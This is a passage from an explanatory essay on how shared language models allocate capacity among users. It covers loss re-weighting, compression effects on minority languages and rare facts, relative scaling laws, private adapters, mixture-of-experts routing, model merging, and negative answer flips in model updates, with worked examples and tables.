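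Stopping early also preserves the effect of loss weights, because they change the order in which a network learns. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and 10 each of two others. With ordinary training, the network could distinguish the two common digits by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. With extra weight on the rare digits, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In a simplified model that they solve exactly, ordinary and weighted training eventually reach the same point.

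Pretraining a large language model is probably closer to this unfinished state. The model trains on much of its text only once or a few times, and its loss can't approach zero because even a perfect model couldn't always predict the next word. Fernandes and colleagues' translation models, with up to a billion parameters, still followed their training weights closely. Fine-tuning is more of a concern, since a large model can train repeatedly on a few thousand preference labels until it fits nearly all of them. A developer who tries to protect a small group by weighting its labels should check on unseen examples whether the weights had any effect.

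### The model that people actually use

Large models are expensive to run, so developers often compress them before customers use them. Quantisation stores each parameter with less precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16. Pruning removes parameters or whole layers. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the large one. Each method reduces what the network can represent, so the compressed model will serve some users less well.

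In 2020, Hooker and colleagues reported that compression amplified errors on under-represented groups. In 2024, Marchisio and colleagues found that quantisation hurt languages in non-Latin scripts most. Later results are less uniform. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which moderate quantisation improved fairness, and others in which the effect depended on the measure.

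For languages, the newer evidence is mostly consistent with the old. *UniComp* (2026) scores compressed models on several abilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 99.9 for knowledge after quantisation, but 90.1 for multilingual performance. After pruning, the scores were 83.7 and 68.2. The difference was smaller in a Qwen model. Compression favoured English speakers, but languages with little training text did not consistently lose more than other languages.

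Wu and colleagues compared how compression affects common and rare facts, using three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and eleven methods of quantisation and pruning. On their main test, the compressed models still answered questions about well-known subjects most accurately, but they lost a larger share of their original accuracy on those questions. With a form of pruning that removes a fixed number of parameters from each small block, the models kept 23 to 40 percentage points more of their original accuracy on rare facts than on facts overall, and 4 to 14 points less on common facts.

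Lucky guesses could explain part of this. Suppose a model answers 50% of common questions and 20% of rare ones correctly, and lucky guesses account for 10 percentage points of each score. If compression removes a fifth of what the model knows and leaves the guesses alone, the scores fall to 42% and 18%. The model then keeps 84% of its accuracy on common questions and 90% on rare ones, although it lost the same fraction of its knowledge of each. The pattern was also less consistent on a second set of questions.

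Individual users may notice compression more than averages suggest. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, cite an earlier finding that quantisation changed 5% to 13.6% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. In Wu and colleagues' tests, even mild compression made 22% to 35% of previously correct answers wrong, and the compressed models' confidence in the wrong answers often stayed fairly high. Opposite changes in different groups can also cancel out in the average. Under one 3-bit method, a model's preference for stereotyped answers rose by about 6 points on examples about men and fell by about 4 on examples about women, while the overall figure hardly changed.

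The same concern applies to models that were small from the start. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) takes questions that models answered correctly in standard American English and rewrites them in other dialects. On two of the tests, accuracy fell by 5 to 20 points in Singaporean and African American English. The losses were generally largest in Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. The models also differed in their training data, so size may not be the cause. Still, someone who uses a small model on a phone can't assume that a result from a much larger model applies to theirs.

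### A smaller loss and an unchanged share

Even where a larger model helps everyone, it may not change how much of the network each user gets. The scaling law of Fernandes and colleagues makes this easy to see, because the fraction of the network that serves a task stays the same at every size. In the earlier made-up example, sharing raised the avoidable part of a task's loss by 19%, and the task had the equivalent of half the network. Starting from an arbitrary size with an avoidable loss of 1, the figures become:

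| Size of network | Loss in a private network | Loss in the shared network | Difference | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 50% |
| 16 times | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 10,000 times | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 50% |

As the model grows, the penalty for sharing it almost disappears in absolute terms, but half the network still serves someone else. It is therefore fair to read this table as showing either that scale removes interference or that scale leaves it unchanged.

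Gaps between groups can even widen while everyone gains. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained 255 models on three datasets and tested them on written English from different countries. They track the ratio of one group's loss to another's,

G(F) = γ·F^Δβ,

where F is the amount of training compute, γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is the difference between the groups' rates of improvement. The loss fell for every variety of English. Compared with US English, the gap narrowed for Canada, stayed roughly flat for Singapore and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. On one dataset, Nigeria and Singapore began within a point of each other. At the largest amount of compute, the gap with US English was about 2% for Singapore and 5% for Nigeria. Varieties with more speakers online tended to improve faster.

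Network size seems to have driven these changes. When Held and colleagues enlarged the network and kept the amount of text fixed, the gaps shifted in much the same way as in the main experiment. When they added text to a network of fixed size, all the varieties improved together and the gaps hardly changed. Divergence isn't inevitable, though, since on a test of academic knowledge the humanities and social sciences began well behind science and mathematics and largely caught up as compute increased. Held and colleagues trained no models on Nigerian English alone, so the study doesn't measure interference.

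For most purposes, a user should care about the absolute loss. Someone who needs to understand a hospital letter benefits from better translation, even if speakers of another language gain more. Relative performance matters when users compete with each other. If two firms use the same model to bid for the same contract, the firm whose language it handles better keeps an advantage even when the model improves for both. Developers can also treat a widening ratio as a warning that more scale won't make performance equal across groups. Held and colleagues note that small differences in loss can correspond to large differences in what a strong model can do.

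A shrinking gap isn't always an improvement. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) reports that larger models give more similar answers to the same question in different languages. This is desirable in mathematics, but where customs differ, it could mean that speakers of smaller languages increasingly get the majority's answer.

### Whether demands grow as fast as capacity

Models have grown, but so have the number of people who use them and the range of things they ask for. Diaz and Madaio (2023), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that this wider use undermines the claim that larger training sets lead to better models for everyone. A model with more users affects more communities, some of which have conflicting values. They extend the curse of multilinguality from languages to values.

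Diaz and Madaio also question how developers measure improvement. A scaling law usually tracks one measure of quality, which may suit some communities and not others. For example, a tool that predicts the next word might become steadily better for professional letters but no more useful for informal messages. A developer who tests only the letters will see an excellent scaling curve. Diaz and Madaio support this with examples and earlier research, but they don't measure how quickly conflicts multiply as a user base grows.

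The ATLAS law implies that four times as many languages need only 1.4 times the parameters. For individual people, the number of parameters needed depends on what the network has to store about each of them. If the logarithmic growth in Bafna and colleagues' theorem carried over to people, labels for eight billion of them would take only about 2.6 times as many extra dimensions as labels for 7,000 languages. Preferences could take far more storage. Storing one person's ranking of ten possible answers takes about 22 bits, since there are 3.6 million possible rankings. If everyone's rankings were unrelated, a million people would need a million times as much storage, and that much again for each new request.

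Real preferences are much more regular than that. Kang's model of personalisation describes each user with a short list of weights on features that all users share. If those weights arrive with the request, as part of a profile, the network may not have to store anything more for a new user. Demand on the shared parameters then grows with the variety of tastes and tasks, which may increase much more slowly than the number of users.

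People also give better models harder work. Those who once asked for a paragraph now ask for a working program, and developers train the same parameters to produce it. If such demands use up the added capacity, a model can keep growing without ever becoming large enough for its users to stop competing for capacity.

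## Separate parameters for separate users: adapters, experts and merged models

A developer who can't make a network large enough for everyone can instead give users some parameters that other people's training doesn't change. Adapters can be private to one user. A mixture of experts sends different requests through different blocks of the network. Model merging trains several models separately and combines their parameters afterwards. All of these methods keep a large shared part, where training for one user can still interfere with training for another.

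### Private adapters

Most adapters for language models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix W. LoRA leaves W fixed and adds an update to it:

W + s·B·A,

where A is a matrix with r rows, B is a matrix with r columns, and s is a scaling factor. The rank r is small. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers, while A and B at rank 8 hold 65,536 between them. In return, the update is limited. Whatever the input, it can change the layer's output only along r directions.

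In 2024, Tan and colleagues proposed One PEFT Per User (OPPU), which gives every user an adapter of this kind. The developer first fine-tunes a shared model on everyone's data for a task and freezes it. The developer then trains each adapter only on its user's history, so training one user's adapter can't change another user's answers.

Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, measured how much of a private adapter is specific to its owner. Each user's adapter held 4.19 million numbers, equivalent to rank-8 updates to two matrices in each of the 32 layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They found the main directions in which one group's adapters changed the model's output, then measured how much of other users' updates lay along them. Across four tasks, 32 directions out of 4,096 captured 54% to 68% of those updates, measured by squared size, while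 32 random directions captured 0.8%. Directions derived from random partitions of the same size captured 14 to 21 percentage points less than those from real users, but still a lot, so part of the overlap probably reflects the task rather than similarities between people.

Sui and colleagues use this overlap to replace private adapters with a shared bank of 32 small updates. They train the bank on one set of users and then freeze it. When a new user makes a request, the system shortlists updates that suit the user's history, picks four that suit the request, and adds a weighted mixture of them to the model. For each new user, it trains only eight parameters, which control further corrections that all users share.

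On the task of choosing tags for films, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared model, no personalisation | 47.0% |
| Shared model with the user's history retrieved into the prompt | 55.2% |
| Private adapter for each user | 61.9% |
| Shared bank, shortlist chosen at random | 49.7% |
| Shared bank, shortlist chosen from the user's history | 63.4% |
| The same, plus the eight trained numbers | 64.5% |

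The eight numbers therefore add only about one point. Most of the personalisation comes from using the history to select among shared parameters, so the result does not show that eight numbers can describe a person. The best choice of updates also varied from one request to the next. On two tasks, differences between requests from the same user accounted for 83% and 61% of the variation in how useful the shared directions were.

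The tasks come from LaMP, a benchmark that includes rating products and writing headlines as a particular user would. These tasks mostly measure habits, so the experiment shows little about people with opposed values. Still, opposed values alone need not make the method fail. If A's update is the exact reverse of B's, both lie along one direction, and each can be represented by a single number whose sign differs between the two users. The method is more likely to fail for people whose updates lie mostly outside the directions common among the users who trained the bank.

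Private adapters can also train at the same time as the shared model. Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, study federated training, in which preference data stays on each user's device. In each round, a server sends out the shared parameters. Each device trains them with its private adapter and returns only its change to the shared parameters. The server then averages these changes. According to their theorem, only the disagreement between users that the adapters haven't captured, and an error that lasts until the adapters have finished learning, impair the shared model's training.

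There is little evidence that users benefit. In an experiment with five simulated users, 120 comparisons each and an 82-million-parameter model, private adapters reduced the size of the shared model's gradients but left accuracy about the same, even on the comparisons used for training. The averaging step also still assigns weights, but equally to each selected user rather than to each comparison.

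### Experts and balanced use

A mixture of experts replaces one block of a network with several parallel blocks, called experts. A router, usually a small layer, scores the experts for each input. The network runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. A developer can therefore add many parameters without adding much computation per request.

The router and the experts learn together, normally without anyone assigning experts to particular tasks or users. An expert that does slightly better early on can receive more inputs, improve faster and then receive still more. In Li and colleagues' text-classification experiments on routing by gradients, ordinary training concentrated on a single expert in 17 of 25 runs when the router chose one expert at a time.

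To prevent this, developers add a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use of the experts. But balanced use is not specialisation. A router that picks experts at random balances them perfectly and separates nobody's examples from anybody else's. In another set of runs, with eight experts and four active at a time, Li and colleagues compared several ways of training the router:

| Training of the router | Experts in substantial use | Purity | Accuracy |
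|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 52% | 0.44 | 75.9% |
| Task loss and a load-balancing loss | 73% | 0.44 | 75.6% |
| Task loss and a reward for grouping similar gradients | 62% | 0.56 | 77.0% |

An expert's purity is the share of its gradients, by size, that comes from the task contributing most to it. The load-balancing loss brought more experts into use but left them just as mixed. Some mixing is desirable, since tasks with similar requirements can benefit from sharing an expert.

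Reward models behave similarly. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, trained reward models with several experts on ordinary preference data. With conventional training, the router weighted the experts nearly equally, and the experts learned to behave almost identically. Wang and colleagues then kept the architecture but added loss terms that favour using few experts per request, balanced use overall, and disagreement between experts. This produced recognisable specialists, for example in competition mathematics or summarising.

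Specialised experts made it much easier to adapt the model to a new preference. Wang and colleagues froze the experts and retrained only the router on 50 comparisons for each of seven preferences, such as humour or scientific rigour. Average accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with specialised experts and 9.6 with conventional ones. The benefit was smaller for simulated individuals from the PersonalLLM dataset, where accuracy rose by 2.5 points with specialised experts and fell by 0.7 with conventional ones. Before adaptation, the specialised model was 1 to 3 points less accurate on the general population's preferences. On one dataset, the loss was concentrated in broad categories where the router often didn't give the highest weight to the best expert for a request.

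*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* shows that complete separation is possible in a simple case, where each task consists of sentence patterns and a table of facts, such as cities and their countries. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove that a one-layer network can send each task to its own expert, and that the expert needs only enough units for that task's patterns and facts. The proof constructs the parameters by hand. In their experiments, training produced clear specialists only when the objective explicitly rewarded sending each task to its own expert. The construction also assumes as many experts as tasks, so total memory grows with the number of tasks even though each request uses only one expert.

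### Routing by stated preference

A router can use a user's stated preferences instead of discovering groups from data. In *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) start with models that each specialise in one quality, such as helpfulness or humour. They compress each model's changes into a LoRA adapter and create further adapters for mixtures of qualities. The user supplies a preference vector, and the system combines the experts whose vectors are nearest to it.

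Suppose there are experts for the helpfulness and humour weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). A user who wants (0.8, 0.2) gets 60% of the first expert and 40% of the balanced one, because 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.4 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.8, 0.2). Small additional routers then adjust the mixture for each request.

This serves users better when an expert was trained for a mixture of preferences close to theirs. When Li and colleagues added one adapter for a particular mixture, the trade-offs improved substantially near that mixture but fell off elsewhere. Adding a second adapter brought results close to those of models trained separately for each preference, with diminishing returns. The adapters use significant memory, which limits the number of experts.

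*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) learns its experts from preference comparisons. For each comparison, the method estimates each expert's responsibility, which is the probability that the comparison reflects the preferences that expert has learned. Each expert then trains mainly on the comparisons for which its responsibility is highest.

In Mix-DPO, an expert's weight is its average responsibility over the whole dataset and is the same for every request. If A supplied 80% of the comparisons and B 20%, and one expert learns A's preferences perfectly while the other learns B's, the experts' weights are 0.8 and 0.2. B then gets an answer from A's expert 80% of the time. Even though the experts have separate parameters, the user who supplied more data gets good answers more often. MoE-DPO avoids this by letting the weights depend on the request or on information about the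 user.

Bohne and colleagues ran small experiments with GPT-2, a model from 2019. They trained Mix-DPO to write film reviews that were positive, informative and grammatical. A version with shared lower layers scored higher than ordinary DPO on sentiment (0.65 against 0.61) and grammar (0.24 against 0.22), but lower on informativeness (0.33 against 0.36). The experts specialised only slightly, with average responsibilities that started at one third each and ended between 0.31 and 0.35. In the MoE-DPO experiment, the router distinguished films from books and had no information about individual users.

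### Fewer experts than groups

No service has an expert for every kind of user, so some users must share one, and training determines which. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised form of their gradient-grouping objective is equivalent to k-means, a standard method that divides points into clusters so as to minimise their total squared distance from the centre of their cluster. Applied to groups of users, the same rule would determine who gets an expert.

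Suppose group A makes up 60% of users and wants style 0, and group C makes up 10% and wants style 1. Group B makes up the remaining 30% and wants something in between. There are two experts, the router knows each user's group, and losses are squared as before. The best division depends on what B wants:

| Style that B wants | Who shares an expert | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
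| 0.3 | A and B | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | B and C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 |

Merging two groups with shares p and q, whose preferred styles are a distance d apart, adds pq/(p + q) × d² to the average loss. Merging a small group with another therefore adds little to the loss unless their tastes are far enough apart. In the first row, C gets its own expert despite being the smallest group. In the second, C has the same size and taste but no longer gets its own expert, because B's taste is closer to C's.

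A load-balancing loss, which keeps hardware use efficient, can make this worse for C. When B wants 0.5, requiring each expert to handle half the users would move some of A's group to the expert that serves B and C. That expert's best style would shift from 0.625 to 0.5, and C's loss would rise from 0.14 to 0.25.

### Merged models

Merging isolates users or tastes during training and brings their parameters together later. In *Rewarded Soups* (2023), Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model for each reward, starting every copy from the same parameters θ₀. If τ_i is the change that training for reward i made, the merged model is

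θ₀ + Σ λ_i τ_i,

where the weights λ_i add up to one and express what the user wants. Changing the weights requires no further training. Jang and colleagues used the same idea in *Personalized Soups* to combine separately trained tastes. It works because copies with the same starting point often stay close enough that the parameters between them also give a good model. Averaging networks with unrelated starting points usually fails.

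Interference returns when the developer adds the changes together. If A's training moved a parameter by −0.4 and B's moved it by +0.4, an equal average leaves it where it began, and neither user gets the behaviour they trained for. Using λ = (1, 0) for A's merged model and (0, 1) for B's avoids this, but the problem remains if one merged model has to serve both, or if one person wants a mixture of two skills that move the same parameter in opposite directions.

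In 2023, Yadav and colleagues proposed a remedy called TIES merging. It discards all but the largest changes in each model. For each parameter, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately, keeps whichever sign has the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose three models changed a parameter by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.5. The plain average is about +0.17. TIES keeps the positive sign and sets the change to +0.5, the average of the first two.

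For models trained on unrelated tasks, TIES can preserve skills that plain averaging would dilute. But if the three changes come from people who disagree, TIES amounts to a vote on each parameter, weighted by the size of each change. The third person is outvoted, and the merged parameter ends up further from what that person wanted than plain averaging would have left it.

Adapters may rarely conflict when they suit the same request. *LoRA on the Go* (Lee, Das and colleagues, 2025) uses a pool of 260 adapters trained on different language tasks. For each request, it tries every adapter, selects the 20 that respond most strongly, and mixes their outputs in proportion to the strength of the response. In about 16% of the selected pairs, the adapters pushed the network's internal values in opposing directions (negative cosine similarity). Lee and colleagues conclude that destructive interference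 isn't a dominant effect.

That finding applies poorly to users with opposed tastes, because the 20 adapters had all responded strongly to the same request, and tasks such as translation and summarising rarely contradict one another. Even without direct conflict, mixing does not always help. It beat the single strongest adapter on four of five groups of tasks, sometimes by a wide margin, but on a set of difficult reasoning problems it scored 38.3% against the single adapter's 43.3%.

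Experts can do better than simple merging when a user wants several things at once. On a test that weighted five qualities equally, the hierarchical experts of Li and colleagues averaged 62.1, compared with 58.2 for rewarded soups. Their system also uses merging to create some of its experts, so choosing between the methods partly means deciding how much to merge before training the routers.

### Modules for each language

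Isolation has worked most clearly for languages. In 2022, Pfeiffer and colleagues introduced X-MOD to counter the curse of multilinguality. Each layer has a small module for each language and parameters that all languages share. Swahili text passes through the Swahili modules, so training on it doesn't change the Hindi ones. Adding languages increases the model's total size but not the number of parameters each language uses.

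Pfeiffer and colleagues compared X-MOD with a model in which the languages shared all parameters. As they increased the number of languages to 75, the shared model got worse, while X-MOD largely avoided the decline and still benefited from positive transfer. They included the modules from the start of pretraining, so the shared parameters learned to work with them. They could also add a language later by training only new modules and word embeddings for it, and the model did about as well on these languages as on those present from the start. The result fits the earlier finding by Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov on separate layers for each language.

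This success depends on conditions that individual users seldom meet. The text usually shows which module to use, and even a language with relatively little text provides far more training data than one person does. Separate modules also take modest resources for 75 languages but would take enormous resources for 75 million users.

### What each method costs

The methods make different demands on the developer and on the user:

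| | Private adapters | Mixture of experts | Merged models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Grows with the number of users | Grows with the number of experts | Grows with the number of qualities or tastes |
| Data from each user | Enough to train an adapter | Enough to choose between experts | A stated preference, or enough data to infer one |
| New users | Start with the shared model | Use existing experts | Get new weights on existing models |
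| Positive transfer | Only through the shared model | Also among users of the same expert | None during separate training, some after merging |

Memory is the main obstacle to private adapters. By Sui and colleagues' accounting, 1,024 users need about 8.6 gigabytes for private adapters and 0.15 gigabytes for the shared bank. At the same rates, a million users would need about 8.4 terabytes for private adapters and 0.17 gigabytes for the bank. The bank takes less memory from 17 users upwards. Lee and colleagues' 260 adapters took 6.8 gigabytes, 22% of the size of the model they modified. Trying them all at the start of a request also takes roughly 0.005 seconds per adapter. A service with private adapters can skip that search because it knows whose adapter to load.

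New users fare worst with private adapters. When Sui and colleagues limited each person to one past record on a news-classification task, private adapters scored 0.536 on a measure that counts every category equally, the same as the shared model without personalisation. The shared bank scored 0.560 with one record and 0.621 with full histories. Experts can also adapt from little data. Wang and colleagues raised accuracy by 14 percentage points by retraining their router on five comparisons.

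Isolating users' parameters also gives up some of the benefit of learning from other users' data. The mathematics experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that a minority with little data can gain from sharing a layer with a majority, even when the majority's tastes conflict with its own. In Sui and colleagues' experiments, private adapters did worse than the shared bank on all six tasks, even with full histories. Users with a lot of data and unusual needs have the most to gain from private parameters, but most users have neither.

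### Whether isolation settles who gets what

There is a good case that private parameters remove the allocation problem altogether. Suppose the shared model is frozen and φ_i is user i's adapter. The total training loss is then

Σ w_i L_i(φ_i).

Each term depends on a different adapter, so the developer can minimise the terms separately, and any positive weights w_i lead to the same adapters. The weight of 0.8, which determined what both users got in the original example, therefore has no effect here. A can have s = 0 and B can have s = 1 even if A supplied four times as much data as B, provided that B supplied enough.

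The objection is that each loss also depends on the shared parameters θ, so it is really L_i(θ, φ_i). Suppose the shared model produces a style s₀ and an adapter can shift it by only a limited amount. If A has 80% of the training weight, the losses are:

| Arrangement | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Shared model frozen at 0.2, adapters that shift s by up to 0.3 | 0 | 0.25 |
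| Shared model and the same adapters trained together | 0.006 | 0.10 |
| Shared model frozen at 0.2, adapters that shift s by up to 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, training puts the shared style at 0.38. Both losses are 84% lower than without adapters, but B's is still 16 times A's. The weight in the shared model stops mattering only if B's adapter can make every change B needs.

How much an adapter can do in practice depends on what the user needs. Adjusting the tone of an answer probably takes a small change, while teaching a model a difficult skill takes a larger one. In tests of the hierarchical experts, reducing the rank of the adapters below 128 noticeably hurt performance in mathematics but had less effect on assistant qualities such as helpfulness and humour. A user whose language or profession barely featured in pretraining may therefore get little help from a small adapter, even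 if it fits that user's history well.

Routing mistakes can also harm users. In one test by Lee and colleagues, a model answered 3.8% of school mathematics problems correctly without an adapter, 14.6% with a mathematics adapter, 2.4% with a medical adapter and 1.4% with a creative writing adapter. Sending someone to the wrong expert can thus be worse than not personalising at all. If a router learns mainly from common requests, it will probably make mistakes more often for unusual users, the people separate experts should help most. A shared bank has the same weakness, since the users who trained it determine which updates are available to everyone else.

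Identifying users by account avoids routing errors between people, but private adapters still need data. A developer has to decide how much history justifies training and storing one, and this threshold favours frequent users. Lowering it doesn't help if the additional adapters are no better than the shared model, as happened on the news task when users had one past record each. People who rarely use a service, or who delete their history, still get the shared model's answers, so the balance between users in its training data fully affects them. If frequent users move to private adapters and stop contributing to the shared model, developers will have to decide whose data should train it instead.

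## Model updates as gains for some users and losses for others

When a developer replaces a shared model with a new version, everyone who relies on it gets the change at once, including people whose data wasn't used to make it. The new version usually does better on average, but it can fail on requests the old one handled well, and most of those failures may affect one group of users.

### Counting gains and losses

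An update causes a positive flip when the new version correctly answers a request that the old one got wrong, and a negative flip when the reverse happens. The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips, so the same change can result from few flips or many. If accuracy on 100 requests rises from 80% to 85%, the update may have corrected five answers and broken none, or corrected all 20 wrong answers and broken 15 right ones.

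The negative flip rate is the fraction of previously correct answers that become wrong in the new version. Some researchers divide by all queries instead, which gives a lower figure.

Take an invented update with nine positive flips and four negative ones per 100 queries. Ten of the queries come from a minority, and the old version served everyone equally well. Suppose that three of the losses and, on average, half a gain fall on the minority:

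| | Queries | Right before | Gained | Lost | Right after | Accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90 | 72 | 8.5 | 1 | 79.5 | 80% to 88% | 1.4% |
| Minority | 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 80% to 55% | 37.5% |
| Everyone | 100 | 80 | 9 | 4 | 85 | 80% to 85% | 5% |

A developer who checks only the bottom row will release this update. Checking the other rows takes more data, because a test set that mirrors real use contains few queries from any small group. Suppose a group has 80 formerly correct answers in the test set and a true negative flip rate of 5%. The developer should expect four flips, but chance could easily produce anywhere from one to eight, a measured rate of about 1% to 10%.

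### Flips in real updates

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in six updates to openly available models. In one example, the older Qwen model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor chose the howler monkey. Five updates were between versions of similar ability with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, was such a large improvement that they treated it separately. They always used each model's most likely next token, so rerunning a model would give the same answer.

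The table gives the negative flip rate on four of their six tests, with the change in accuracy in percentage points in brackets:

| Update | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harder mathematics (MATH) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 29.3% (+2.1) | 2.6% (+3.1) | 5.2% (+7.5) | 13.5% (+2.8) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% (−0.6) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 10.1% (+2.2) |
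| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3% (+1.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 14.0% (+9.4) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 27.4% (+8.2) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 11.7% (+8.5) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% (+14.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

A small change in average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. On the 3,000 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3 missed 365 that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly and correctly answered about 428 that Qwen2.5 had missed, for a net gain of 63. Even with a 36-point rise in accuracy in school mathematics, the new version of Gemma failed on 32 of the 657 problems that the old one had solved.

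Luck accounts for some of the flips on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options, the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that guessed at random twice would lose three quarters of its correct answers the second time, so the flip rates of 29% to 47% on this test don't mean that the models forgot that much. The lowest rate in the table came from a model that already solved more than 90% of the problems. Today's stronger models may flip fewer answers on these tests, though users also bring them harder work.

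These negative flips also don't identify the cause of the losses, so they don't show that training for one purpose overwrote what the model had learned for another. Gemma 2 and Qwen3 have layers of different widths from the models they replaced, so each is a new network rather than the old one trained further.

Sheng and Lu measured flip rates across questions rather than groups of users, so their rates don't show whether the losses are spread evenly or fall on the same people, as in the invented example. Finding out would require test queries labelled by language, dialect or user group, and a separate flip rate for each. Results can improve for one group while getting worse for another, as happened in one of Zhao and colleagues' datasets when the minority got extra weight in training.

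### Predicting which answers will flip

If developers could predict which correct answers an update would break, they could send risky requests to a person or to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested whether the old model's low confidence in an answer predicts that the update will break it. Their score is the chance that a random broken answer ranks as riskier than a random answer that stayed correct, so 50% is no better than guessing. Low confidence scored 74% to 84% on MMLU-Pro but only 44% to 64% on HumanEval, a programming test, so an update can also break answers that the old model gave with confidence.

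The new version's confidence was the best general guide on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text often helped. No signal was best across all tasks or all updates, and combining several signals rarely beat using the best one alone.

Prediction is also harder in real use, where nobody has marked which of the old version's answers were right. On MMLU-Pro, the new version's confidence scored 82% to 85% when Sheng and Lu considered only questions the old version had answered correctly. It scored 59% to 63% on all questions, probably because the new version also has low confidence on many questions that both versions get wrong.

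### Methods that limit losses

Developers can instead train the new version to keep the old one's correct answers. Sheng and Lu cite a method by Echterhoff and colleagues (2024) that trains a compatibility adapter between two versions. It belongs to a family of distillation methods that use the old version as the model to imitate. This requires extra training, which the developer may have to repeat for each new pair of versions.

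Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image classifiers that have to learn new categories. More categories leave less room between them, so the margin by which the correct category wins tends to shrink and a small shift can flip the answer. Their method gives the new categories a head start during training. If z_i is the network's score for category i and y is the correct category, the loss is

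−log( e^(z_y + Δ_y) / Σ_i e^(z_i + Δ_i) ),

where Δ_i is a positive number k for new categories and zero for old ones. To recognise an old category during training, the network has to overcome the head start, so it learns a wider margin. In use, the head start disappears and the wider margin remains.

A large k would leave the network poor at recognising the new categories. Ricci and colleagues therefore also train it to imitate two other models on the examples those models classify correctly. One is the old version, and the other is a new model trained from scratch on all the categories, which the developer has to train in addition to the final one.

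On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, an ordinary update made 21% of formerly correct answers wrong, and this method made 14% wrong. On the larger ImageNet, the rates were 12% and 8%. (Ricci and colleagues divide by all the images of old categories, so their rates have been converted to the definition used here.) Error on the old CIFAR-100 categories was 33.3% before the update, 40.4% after an ordinary update and 34.3% with this method.

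Overall error was nearly the same with the ordinary update (39.1%) and the new method (38.6%), so protecting the old categories probably raised error on the new ones. If the old and new categories had the same number of test images, error on the new categories would have risen from about 38% to 43%. A method like this would favour existing users over newcomers if it were applied to people, and k would set how strongly. But classifying images is much simpler than answering open-ended requests, so the experiment doesn't show how well the approach would work in a chatbot.

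A service can also keep the old version running and use it for risky requests. Sheng and Lu tested this fallback by sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model:

| Update and test | Signal | Negative flips repaired | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, school mathematics | Difference between versions | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, short programs | Difference between versions | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
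| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | Difference between versions | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Choosing requests at random would have repaired about 10%. Overall accuracy still rose in only one case, because the fallback also discards correct answers from the new model. Using the new model's confidence to choose requests would have repaired 40% of the flips in the mathematics test but none in the Gemma test. Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results, so a developer with a fresh update might do worse. The service also has to keep two models available, and comparing them means running both on the same text.

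Letting users choose between the versions avoids having to predict which one suits each of them, at least for people who know which they prefer. OpenAI gave some of its users this choice in 2025.

### GPT-4o and its successors

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default for everyone logged in to ChatGPT (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*), and most users lost access to the older GPT-4o. Many protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to keep GPT-4o for paying users and to watch how many used it before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

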